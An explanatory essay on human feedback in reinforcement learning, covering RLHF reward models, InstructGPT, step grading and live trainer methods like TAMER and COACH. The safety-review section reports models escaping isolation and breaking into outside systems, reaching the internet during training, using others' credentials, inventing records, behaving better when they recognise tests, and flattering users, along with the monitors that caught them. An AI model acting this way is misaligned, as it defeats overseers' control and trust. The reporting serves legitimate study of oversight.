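# Human-in-the-Loop Feedback During Reinforcement Learning: Keeping Evaluators Involved Throughout Training, and What It Does for Value Alignment

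## How reinforcement learning uses human judgement

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system tries something, it receives a number rating the result, and an algorithm adjusts it to make highly rated behaviour more likely. In chess or a video game, a program can calculate this number. In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, people score, compare or correct what the system does, and their judgement guides the training. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), began with simulated robots and Atari games and reached the public in 2022 with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot.

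People can give all their judgements before reinforcement learning begins, or keep judging while the system changes. Many writers expect continual judging to produce systems that are more accurate and closer to human values. Whether it does depends a good deal on where the judgement enters the training.

### Policy, reward and the training loop

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the loop with a thermostat learning to keep a room at 70°F. At each moment, the thermostat reads the temperature, say 65°F, and turns the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action for each temperature. It starts out more or less random, so the room swings between hot and cold and the thermostat earns little reward. The algorithm makes the actions that led to reward more likely,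 lets the thermostat run again, and repeats. After many rounds, the policy becomes something like "on below 70, off otherwise".

Nobody wrote that rule down or told the algorithm how fast the room heats up. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines the general aim of reinforcement learning as learning a policy that roughly maximises long-term reward without an accurate description of the environment.

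The same loop can train a language model, with some changes that Lambert lists. The policy is the language model, the situation is a prompt, and the action is a whole response, which usually gets a single score. In the standard arrangement, the response doesn't affect the next prompt, which comes from a dataset. The policy starts as a model that already writes fluent text, rather than a random one, and training can damage that ability.

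### Why "be helpful" has no formula

The thermostat is an easy case because a thermometer measures what its owner cares about. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. Its reward would have to be some function of its sensor readings, but it isn't clear which function. A designer can write a rough approximation, but the resulting behaviour usually satisfies the approximation and not the designer. This is called reward hacking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) cites agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

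Goals like "be helpful" and "act decently" are even harder to specify. A program can count words, look for polite phrases or check that a response mentions the topic, but a policy can raise all of those scores without helping anyone. People also leave part of what they want unstated. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the user's intention as including both the explicit aim of following the instruction and the implicit aims of staying truthful and avoiding bias and harm.

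These aims can also conflict. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recent language model, says that safety can conflict with instruction-following and that greater helpfulness can reduce accuracy. A formula would need to give each aim a fixed weight, but the right weights surely vary from one request to the next. Some outputs can be checked mechanically, such as by running code against its tests (a verifiable reward), but the Beam team found no easy check of that sort for helpfulness or safety.

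People can often recognise good behaviour when they see it. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback, although it is unclear how anyone would write a reward function for one.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Christiano and colleagues argue that having a person supply the reward every time the agent acts would take too much human time, because the systems they had in mind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They instead collected a modest number of human judgements and trained a second model, called the reward model, to predict them. The reward model's predictions then served as the rewards. In their experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

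The judgements are usually comparisons, in which an evaluator sees two outputs and picks the better one. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in early trials that people struggled to score individual outputs consistently on a fine-grained scale, and in synthetic tests that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Comparisons can also be quick. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds to judge each pair of one- to two-second video clips.

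To turn choices into scores, researchers borrow a formula from Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. The reward model gives each output a score, rA and rB, and the probability that an evaluator prefers A is

P(A beats B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72. Since 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) is about 0.73, the formula predicts that evaluators will choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

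The predicted preference depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same 73% as scores of 102 and 101, or of −4 and −5. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win and the ratings have no natural zero. A high score therefore means only that evaluators would probably prefer an output to those with lower scores, and all of them may be bad.

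For a language model, the reward model is typically a copy of the model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It is trained on pairs of outputs that people have already judged, with a penalty of −log P for each pair, where P is the probability it gave to the output the person chose. If it gave the chosen output 73%, the penalty is 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, the chosen output would get only 27% and the penalty would be 1.31. Over thousands of pairs, this pushes the reward model to give higher scores to the kinds of output the evaluators tend to like.

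The fit can't be perfect, because people disagree and make mistakes. When choosing among four outputs, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Christiano and colleagues allowed for some error by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so the probability their formula predicts never rises above 95%, however wide the gap.

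Reinforcement learning then proceeds as it did for the thermostat, with the reward model in the thermometer's place and one safeguard added. The KL penalty subtracts reward as the policy's responses become much more likely than they were under the model it started from. Ziegler and colleagues write the adjusted reward as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives that response, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would have given it. β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy is ten times as likely as the starting model to give a response, and β is 0.1, the response loses about 0.23 points. The average of the logarithm over the policy's responses is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting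 model. The penalty keeps the text coherent and close to the kind of output for which the reward model's scores are meaningful. This limits overoptimization, in which the score rises while quality stalls or falls.

### What "human in the loop" leaves open

IBM's *What is human-in-the-loop?* applies the term "human-in-the-loop" to any system in which people take part "at some point in the AI workflow". In robotics, the term often has a much narrower meaning. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) uses it for a supervisor who watches a robot practise and takes over the controls when it gets into trouble. A claim about "human-in-the-loop training" could be true in only one of these senses, so it helps to ask how often people judge, what they do, and how their judgement reaches the policy.

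Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared the main schedules for collecting judgements, using a large model in place of human judges. With offline feedback, all comparisons are between outputs of the starting model. The reward model learns from these, the policy trains against it, and no further judgements are collected. With batched feedback, called periodic in the paper, judgements are collected in rounds. Each round added 25,600 comparisons of outputs from the latest policy, and the researchers then retrained both models from their starting points on all the comparisons gathered so far. With fully online feedback, they made a small adjustment to the reward model and then to the policy after every 64 comparisons, without restarting either model.

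Real projects don't always fit one of these categories. Ouyang and colleagues, who built InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, note that one can keep collecting comparisons and training the reward model and policy in a repeated cycle, but most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues gathered labels throughout a run but retrained the reward model only 19 times.

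Offline feedback is different from *offline reinforcement learning*. In the wider field, as Chen and colleagues use the terms, offline reinforcement learning means that the algorithm learns from a fixed record of past actions and takes no new ones. With offline feedback, the policy still produces new responses throughout training and the reward model still scores them, but people have stopped giving feedback.

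As for what people do, comparing is just the most common option. Kaufmann and colleagues catalogue many others:

- Evaluators can score or criticise a single output. This is simple to ask for, but with nothing to compare against, it is hard to stay consistent.
- They can correct the behaviour, either by repairing it afterwards or by stepping in while the agent acts. A correction carries more information than a comparison and takes more skill and attention.
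- They can demonstrate the task from scratch, if they are able to do it. A policy that learns only from demonstrations struggles to become better than the demonstrator.
- They can stop the run. A stop shows that something was going wrong and leaves open what should have happened, so the survey treats it as a supplement to other feedback.

Comparisons also have a weakness, because each one carries very little information. Someone who prefers A to B may have liked its facts, tone or length, and the label is the same in every case.

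Human judgements can change the policy directly or through a reward model. COACH, a method from 2017, changes it directly. It treats a trainer's "good" or "bad" as evidence that an action was better or worse than what the policy normally does, and adjusts the policy accordingly. For language models, direct preference optimization updates the policy on the comparisons themselves, with no separate reward model, as Lambert describes it. Skipping the reward model removes one source of error. But where live feedback is the only signal, as in some of the early systems that Christiano and colleagues discuss, the policy learns only while the trainer is present. A reward model can keep scoring after the trainer leaves, but those scores can also keep being wrong, and much of the case for fresh feedback rests on that possibility.

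The answers combine in almost any way. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) examines an approach to driving in which people intervene and demonstrate while the agent learns. InstructGPT's evaluators wrote example answers, which the language model learned to imitate directly. They also compared finished texts, mostly before reinforcement learning began, and those comparisons affected the policy only through a reward model. People call both approaches human-in-the-loop learning, but I would not expect evidence about one to apply to the other without further argument.

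### The claim, and what it could mean

In *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that human input during learning improves the agent's performance by allowing repeated updates, and that it brings human values and expertise into the process. *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment in Education for Trustworthy Learning Environments* (2025) makes a similar claim about values alone, describing alignment as "not a one-time achievement but a continuous process". But it recommends audits, reporting channels for teachers and parents, and periodic revision of policies, all of which a school could carry out with a model whose human feedback was entirely offline.

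*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) argues that current methods introduce values only after a model has its core abilities, which leaves those values shallow and easy to dislodge. It proposes making values part of training from the first token. If that is right, continual feedback that begins late in training has the same problem, whatever its schedule.

One version of the claim that experiments can test is that human judgement of the current policy throughout reinforcement learning produces a model that is more accurate and closer to human values than the same amount of judgement collected beforehand. The amount has to be the same because continual feedback often means more feedback, which may well help on any schedule.

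"More accurate and closer to human values" can mean at least three things. The first is that evaluators prefer the output. RLHF trains for this, and researchers measure it with a win rate, the share of comparisons that one model wins against another. The second is that the output is correct, which takes an answer key, a test or an expert to establish. The third is that the behaviour fits human values, which has no agreed measure.

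Within a single conversation, people can approve of a response that isn't beneficial. An evaluator who doesn't look up a date may prefer a confident, well-organised answer that gets it wrong to a clumsy correct one. Clear and accurate instructions for reading a partner's private messages may please the person who asked, even though it may be wrong to give them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes positive feedback from people as "a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour", limited by human error and bias.

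InstructGPT also improved more on some measures than on others. Ouyang and colleagues found that evaluators preferred its outputs to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, it made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). It was not significantly better on two standard tests of social bias. These results measure, respectively, preference, one kind of accuracy, and one small part of what people might mean by values. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not with any broader notion of "human values".

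## What people do at each stage of training, from pretraining to release

InstructGPT is a useful example because it went through most of the stages that language models still go through. It started as GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of internet text, a stage called pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate answers that people had written. People then compared the model's answers, and OpenAI used those comparisons to train a reward model, which scored answers during reinforcement learning.

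According to figures from Ouyang and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together used less than 2% as much computation as pretraining, which took place before people judged any of the model's outputs.

### Pretraining

Nobody judges a model's outputs during ordinary pretraining. The model learns to reproduce whatever the text contains, including insults, false claims and people's private details. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried to introduce preferences at this stage. They called the approach pretraining with human feedback, although programs did the scoring. One program estimated how toxic each sentence was, another counted personal details such as email addresses, and a third counted breaches of Python's style rules. The toxicity scorer had learned from comments that people had rated, so human judgement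 played an indirect part.

Conditional training, the method that worked best, puts a "good" marker in front of each sentence or line of code that scores above a threshold and a "bad" marker in front of the rest. The model trains on all of it in the usual way and learns which kind of text follows each marker. When people use the model, they start it off with the "good" marker. The model can therefore pick up facts and vocabulary from an offensive page without writing like that page by default. Discarding such pages also reduced bad outputs, but it made the models significantly less capable on two of the three tasks.

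Conditional training cut the average toxicity score of a small model from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Korbak and colleagues then tested whether the timing of the scores mattered by pretraining some models normally on the first 50% or 90% of the text and using the scores only for the rest. For personal details, the final score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with scoring throughout, 0.0018 with scoring in the last half, and 0.0023 with scoring in the last tenth. Under automated attack, models trained with scores throughout leaked only as much after ten rounds of prompts as the late-scored models did after one.

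This is weaker evidence for involving feedback from start to finish than it looks, because the models that got feedback early also got two to ten times as much scored text. Korbak and colleagues link the result to the quantity of feedback. The programs that scored the training text also scored the finished models, so it is unclear how much improvement a human reader would have seen. The models that got feedback only late learned by supervised methods. The researchers had tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because their results with it weren't competitive.

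Later work also judges text before the model learns from it, and language models now do much of the judging. People still decide what counts as harm, but they don't read the text themselves. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) used GPT-4 and a smaller model to sort text into five levels of risk. A third model then applied the same scoring instructions to the pretraining data. Where two scoring methods disagreed, the pipeline kept the more severe score to reduce the amount of harmful text it missed.

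The best time to introduce safety measures during pretraining may depend on how the finished model generates text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) examines two such measures. One rewrites harmful passages to keep the facts and add context about the risks, and the other turns the worst passages into examples of a request and a refusal. With ordinary text generation, the finished models were safest against attack when these measures began in the middle of pretraining, but with SafeBeam, a generation method that favours safer continuations, starting at the beginning was safest.

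In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and varied how many of the training documents described AI behaving well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training, which is all training after pretraining, weakened the effect but did not remove it. This gives some support to the concern that feedback late in training has to counteract tendencies a model has already learned.

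In all of this work, people judge text that the model reads, rather than responding to what the model does. This early feedback has little in common with watching a policy as it changes and repeatedly correcting it.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

For InstructGPT, people's work began after pretraining. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates took a screening test that had them flag sensitive text, rank outputs and write answers to delicate prompts. OpenAI looked for people who agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time, but this was a soft cutoff. It also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. Those hired were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia.

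The contractors' first job was to write demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. The training set had about 13,000 prompts, and the contractors had written nearly 90% of them, because customers did not yet send GPT-3 many instructions. The contractors did somewhat less writing than these figures suggest, because the researchers made several prompts out of some instructions by swapping the examples they contained.

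The second job was to compare outputs for about 33,000 training prompts, 80% of them from customers. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine outputs, which is much quicker than judging every pair separately. Ranking four outputs yields 6 comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. Because comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily, the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled them all together. They fixed this by having the model process all the comparisons for a prompt at once.

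Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The researchers also trained reward models while leaving out one group of contractors at a time. These models predicted the left-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they had learned from. So a reward model could predict a contractor's choice nearly as well as another contractor could. To save money, the researchers had only one person label most comparisons, so the data rarely showed where people disagreed.

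Reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts, all from customers, with no human labels.

The results partly separate the effects of the stages. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT 73% of the time over a model of the same size that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, so comparisons and reinforcement learning added a good deal to what demonstrations had achieved. Contractors even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, favoured InstructGPT over GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group.

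Some of GPT-3's disadvantage came from how people prompted it. InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 fell from 85% to 71% when the researchers added a few example instructions and answers to GPT-3's prompt.

Truthfulness improved less evenly. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size.

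InstructGPT's toxicity depended on the prompt. When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. This suggests that training made the model better at following instructions but did little to make it avoid toxic text.

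The bias tests compared the probabilities a model gives to two sentences that differ in, for example, the gender of the person described. An unbiased model would give both the same probability. InstructGPT was about as biased as GPT-3 on this measure, and it became more biased when instructed to be respectful, apparently because the instruction made its choices more certain in general.

The instructions to contractors also seem to have had unintended effects on the policy. Ouyang and colleagues had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters, and suspect that this is partly why the finished model sometimes hedged on easy questions. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, for example, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

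Contractors put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but reversed that order in the final evaluation. Someone involved throughout could in principle have noticed the mismatch and corrected the training labels, but the experiment didn't test this.

InstructGPT is strong evidence that evaluators much prefer models trained with human judgement after pretraining. But Ouyang and colleagues did not compare continual with one-time feedback, so their work doesn't show whether that judgement should continue during reinforcement learning. Lambert notes that other developers later collected comparisons in repeated rounds, for early versions of Claude and for Llama 2.

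### Grading each step of a solution

A single comparison doesn't show which steps in a long piece of reasoning are wrong. If a twenty-step solution to a maths problem ends in the wrong answer, the reward model has to infer where the mistake was. Even a solution that reaches the right answer may contain wrong steps.

For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people grade each step of a solution. The solutions came from a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained with reinforcement learning. Evaluators knew the correct final answer but had no worked solution. They marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for valid steps that made no progress toward the answer. For most of the project, they stopped at the first negative step. If a solution turned 5x = 2(3x − 7) into 5x = 6x − 7, for instance, they would mark that line as negative and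 move on to another solution.

The training set contained about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To qualify, most evaluators had to label 30 test questions and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers then mixed more test questions into the work and removed evaluators whose labeling quality dropped too far.

A reward model learned to predict the probability that each step was correct. It scored a whole solution by multiplying these probabilities, so a single doubtful step could lower the score sharply. Five steps at 95% each give a score of 0.77, but if one of the five falls to 20%, the score drops to 0.16.

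Lightman and colleagues used this score to choose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem. The chosen solution had the right answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. They also compared the step-graded reward model with one trained only on whether final answers were right, which a program could check. On 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions each, choosing by the step-graded model's score gave a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer-graded model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

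The two reward models had learned from quite different sets of solutions, so the researchers ran a smaller and fairer test. Human labels were too expensive, so the large step-graded model acted as a simulated evaluator. When the researchers kept the solutions the same and varied only the form of feedback, step grading did better at every amount of data. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues had found the two about equal on primary-school maths. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to scale, since their own results also show that a little step grading works about as well as a lot of answer grading.

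This project did involve people repeatedly, with most labels collected in ten rounds. Between rounds, the researchers retrained the reward model and used it to find solutions that it scored highly despite their wrong answers. In the simulated version, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful. But when the researchers tried retraining the model that chose the solutions between rounds there, training became unstable and the resulting reward models were no better. They still expected retraining to help but said they had no concrete evidence that it would.

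The model writing the solutions also stayed the same throughout. The experiment shows that careful human grading produces a better judge of mathematical reasoning, but not how a policy behaves after training against that judge.

Researchers have found several ways to automate step grading since 2023, when Lightman and colleagues wrote that there was no simple way to do it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) traces the change from human labels to automatically constructed ones, and then to labels from formal verification tools, which check reasoning by strict logical rules. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, to train a model that reads proofs in ordinary language. Lean therefore replaces the human grader during training.

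Formal checks don't exist for every kind of step. *PRO-Step* (2026) concerns systems that search for documents before answering a question, and uses a language model to grade each search, piece of reasoning and answer. The research team checked 50 examples by hand and agreed with 84% of the model's step labels. A stronger model also checked the labels. Its agreement with them, measured by kappa (where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning. Reasoning steps made up just a tenth of this second check, and the paper attributes their low figure to the subjectivity of judging whether a thought was useful. That explanation seems right, but it also means that automatic grading is least dependable for steps where no program can supply the answer.

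*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* objects more generally that a learned step grader is still a reward model. A policy can learn to exploit it, whether the grader learned from people or from machines.

### Testing and review before release

Once a model can do its job, people's judgement influences what happens to the model more than what it learns. InstructGPT's contractors tested it on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Companies now do much more. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's lifecycle into research, use by staff, and release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed account in Japanese, describes what happens between these stages.

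A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before moving to the next stage. An internal Safety Advisory Group can check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI tightened its requirements after an incident in July 2026, when a research model escaped its isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

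The first move, from research to staff use, is very risky because the model gains access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before this move, OpenAI tests how well the model behaves and how easy it is to monitor. Some tests check for a particular failure, such as getting around a security restriction, and others replay records of staff using the company's coding tool, Codex. Staff then use the model for real work, and their findings inform the release decision. Those who use Codex must generally also use a feature that flags risky-looking actions and refers them back to the user. This is one of the few points at which a person decides about a single action.

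Before release, developers run more safety tests and automated attacks on the model. Outside organisations also test the most capable models. After release, AI agents and human investigators look for misuse and for misbehaviour by the model.

Much of the testing is automated too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed tests, simulated continuations of real conversations, and "auditor agents", which are AI systems that repeatedly change a task to find a way to make the model misbehave. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. One weakness of the fixed tests is that models may recognise them and behave better than they would in real use. In one study, however, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still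 tended to do better in real use.

OpenAI has also begun to let outsiders examine its training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations would work with the company's internal models and systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, one of them, Goodfire, will analyse models while they train. Another, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Their reports are still to come.

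There is little public evidence of how well these reviews work. People do sometimes stop a run. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had halted reinforcement learning on its newest model for two weeks. But OpenAI's current process is new, and the company is the main source of information about it. Testing before release has also missed problems, as when OpenAI had to withdraw an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that flattered users.

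### Stages that usually have no person in them

Pretraining generally runs without anyone judging the model's outputs, and programs or other models do most of the scoring of its text. They also do more of the grading of reasoning steps than they used to. People were once essential for comparisons, but Lambert reports that nobody outside the companies knows how much of the feedback behind the latest models is human. Many teams new to RLHF skip human comparisons because good ones are expensive and hard to organise. People now spend much of their effort writing prompts and devising tasks that are difficult for the best models.

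For the claim that people are involved continually, their absence matters most during reinforcement learning itself. A reward model or an automatic check scores each output, and the policy changes in response before anyone has read it. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI controls the research stage so tightly partly because a huge number of actions go ahead during training without a person looking at each one. OpenAI does track automated warnings of misbehaviour during a run and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause it. People therefore oversee the run as a whole, but the policy receives no human labels from this oversight.

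For example, on September 20, 2026, an agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. Its monitors now alert security staff and stop the job automatically when they detect that a model has reached the internet.

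## People who reward or correct the agent while it acts

In the most literal form of human-in-the-loop learning, a person, whom researchers usually call the trainer, watches an agent and responds as it acts. The trainer may reward or punish the agent, take over its controls, or block an action before it happens. This approach suits robots and video games because an onlooker can follow the agent's behaviour action by action.

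### Reward and punishment at the press of a key

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, a system that lets people with no programming experience teach an agent with two keys, one for reward and one for punishment. The agent learns to predict the trainer's feedback and acts on its predictions, in a loop:

- The agent acts, and the trainer presses a key or does nothing.
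- After a press, the algorithm compares the feedback with what it had predicted for that action and adjusts its predictions to reduce the error. If the trainer does nothing, the predictions stay as they were, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention.
- The agent predicts the feedback for every action now open to it and takes the one with the highest prediction.

Ordinary reinforcement learning is harder because the algorithm has to work out how an action affects rewards that arrive much later. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer already takes these later effects into account when giving feedback. Someone who sees a Tetris piece leave an awkward gap can punish the move immediately. TAMER therefore tries to maximise only the immediate feedback. It also works without random experiments, because repeated punishment eventually lowers an action's predicted feedback below that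 of some alternative, which the agent then tries.

In Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece per second, so it was clear which move a key press referred to. In Mountain Car, where a car rocks back and forth between two hills to build up speed, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, which is too fast for people to judge each action. Knox and Stone assumed that a press was equally likely to refer to any moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, and they divided the credit among the actions by how much of that window each one filled. If the press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

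Nine people trained Tetris agents. After two practice runs, their agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game, when the other learning methods in the comparison cleared five at most. The best of those methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but only after thousands of games. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the agent any better. Live feedback made the agent learn very quickly at first, but its performance levelled off at a low level, at least with this simple prediction model.

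A more powerful model of the trainer's feedback can help the agent perform better. *Deep TAMER* (2017) used a deep neural network to predict feedback in Atari Bowling directly from screen pixels. The agents beat their own trainers' scores after 7 minutes of training and an expert's after 15, so a trainer doesn't need to be a good player.

### Why praise depends on the learner

TAMER works best if the trainer's opinion of an action stays the same, but Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved. They didn't test this.

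In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people's feedback on an action depends on how the agent behaved earlier. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The dogs behaved differently at first, but in the last of three episodes they all took the same mediocre route, which avoided the squares but was longer than necessary. On a scale from −50 to 50, trainers rated the first step of this route +9.8 on average if the dog had previously walked straight through the forbidden squares, −18.3 if it had always taken the mediocre route, and −10.8 if it had been taking the best one.

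A reward, in the usual sense, would be the same in all three cases. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that the feedback is closer to what reinforcement learning calls the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward to expect if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the total to expect if it follows its current policy from s onward. The advantage is therefore how much better or worse the action is than what the agent normally does.

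Suppose the best route is worth 10, the mediocre route 6, and the route through the forbidden squares 2. While the dog nearly always crosses the squares, V is about 2, so the mediocre route has an advantage of about +4 and deserves praise. Once the dog has learned the best route, V is about 10 and the mediocre route's advantage is about −4, so a trainer who praised that route earlier is being consistent in scolding the dog for it now.

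COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, puts the trainer's feedback where the advantage would normally go in a standard update of the policy:

change in θ = α × f × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here θ is the policy's adjustable numbers, α is the step size, and f is the feedback. The last term is the direction to move θ to make the action more likely. Praise moves θ in that direction, punishment moves it the opposite way, and silence leaves it unchanged. COACH applies each piece of feedback to what the agent was doing a moment earlier, to allow for the evaluator's reaction time. It can also spread feedback over a longer run of past actions.

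The two algorithms respond differently when praise fades. As an agent adopts a good action, V rises towards Q and the advantage shrinks to zero, so under COACH a trainer can stop praising a skill the agent has mastered. TAMER treats weaker praise as a sign that the action is worth less. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this problem with TAMER on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They used many quick rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still. After they gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward, because one reward was less than TAMER had learned to predict for staying still.

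With COACH, the TurtleBot learned five behaviours, such as following the ball or going back and forth between the two objects, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned three of them. But the only trainer was one of the researchers, who used teaching strategies that COACH was designed to support. The result is therefore stronger evidence that COACH can work than that it would work for most people.

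*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges when the feedback equals the advantage exactly. Real trainers can't see the policy and have to guess at it from the agent's behaviour, so their feedback will only approximate the advantage.

If feedback depends on how the learner currently behaves, old feedback can mislead even when it was right at the time. If a trainer praised a poorly trained dog for taking a better route than usual, the same praise would teach a well-trained dog to take a worse one. This is a reason to keep asking people for feedback as the agent learns, although it applies less to comparisons, because an evaluator who judges two outputs against each other has less need to remember how the agent used to behave.

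### How live trainers behave

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had 18 people teach a simulated robot to bake a cake by sending it positive and negative rewards. On average, 69.8% of a trainer's rewards were positive. Most trainers gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly. They may have wanted to encourage it, or may have stopped punishing it because it showed no reaction. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues also found more reward than punishment in every condition of two Tetris experiments.

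People also used rewards to give hints. Trainers in the cake study could attach a reward to an object, and 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. The robot had done nothing useful with the object, so the trainers were presumably telling it what to pick up next. The algorithm couldn't use these hints and treated them as ordinary rewards.

Feedback often declines over a session, as it did in Knox and Stone's Tetris study. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that trainers may be getting tired or may have less to correct. The difference matters because a trainer's silence is informative only if it reflects satisfaction rather than boredom. None of these studies measured fatigue separately. Feedback doesn't always decline, though. Thomaz and colleagues expected it to, but found that rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training. In interviews,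 trainers said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping.

Knox and colleagues programmed some Tetris-playing agents to choose worse moves whenever their trainer's feedback slowed down. Among trainers who were good enough to teach the game at all, this seemed to bring in more feedback, although the groups were small and the difference was only marginally significant. But across all trainers, these agents learned to play worse than agents that always made the move they predicted to be best. One possible reason is that people spent their effort grading bad moves, when the agent needed help choosing between good ones. This result counts against assuming that more human involvement is better in itself.

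The same researchers told some people that they were teaching and others that they were critiquing a recording. The framing made no detectable difference to how much feedback people gave or how well the agents learned.

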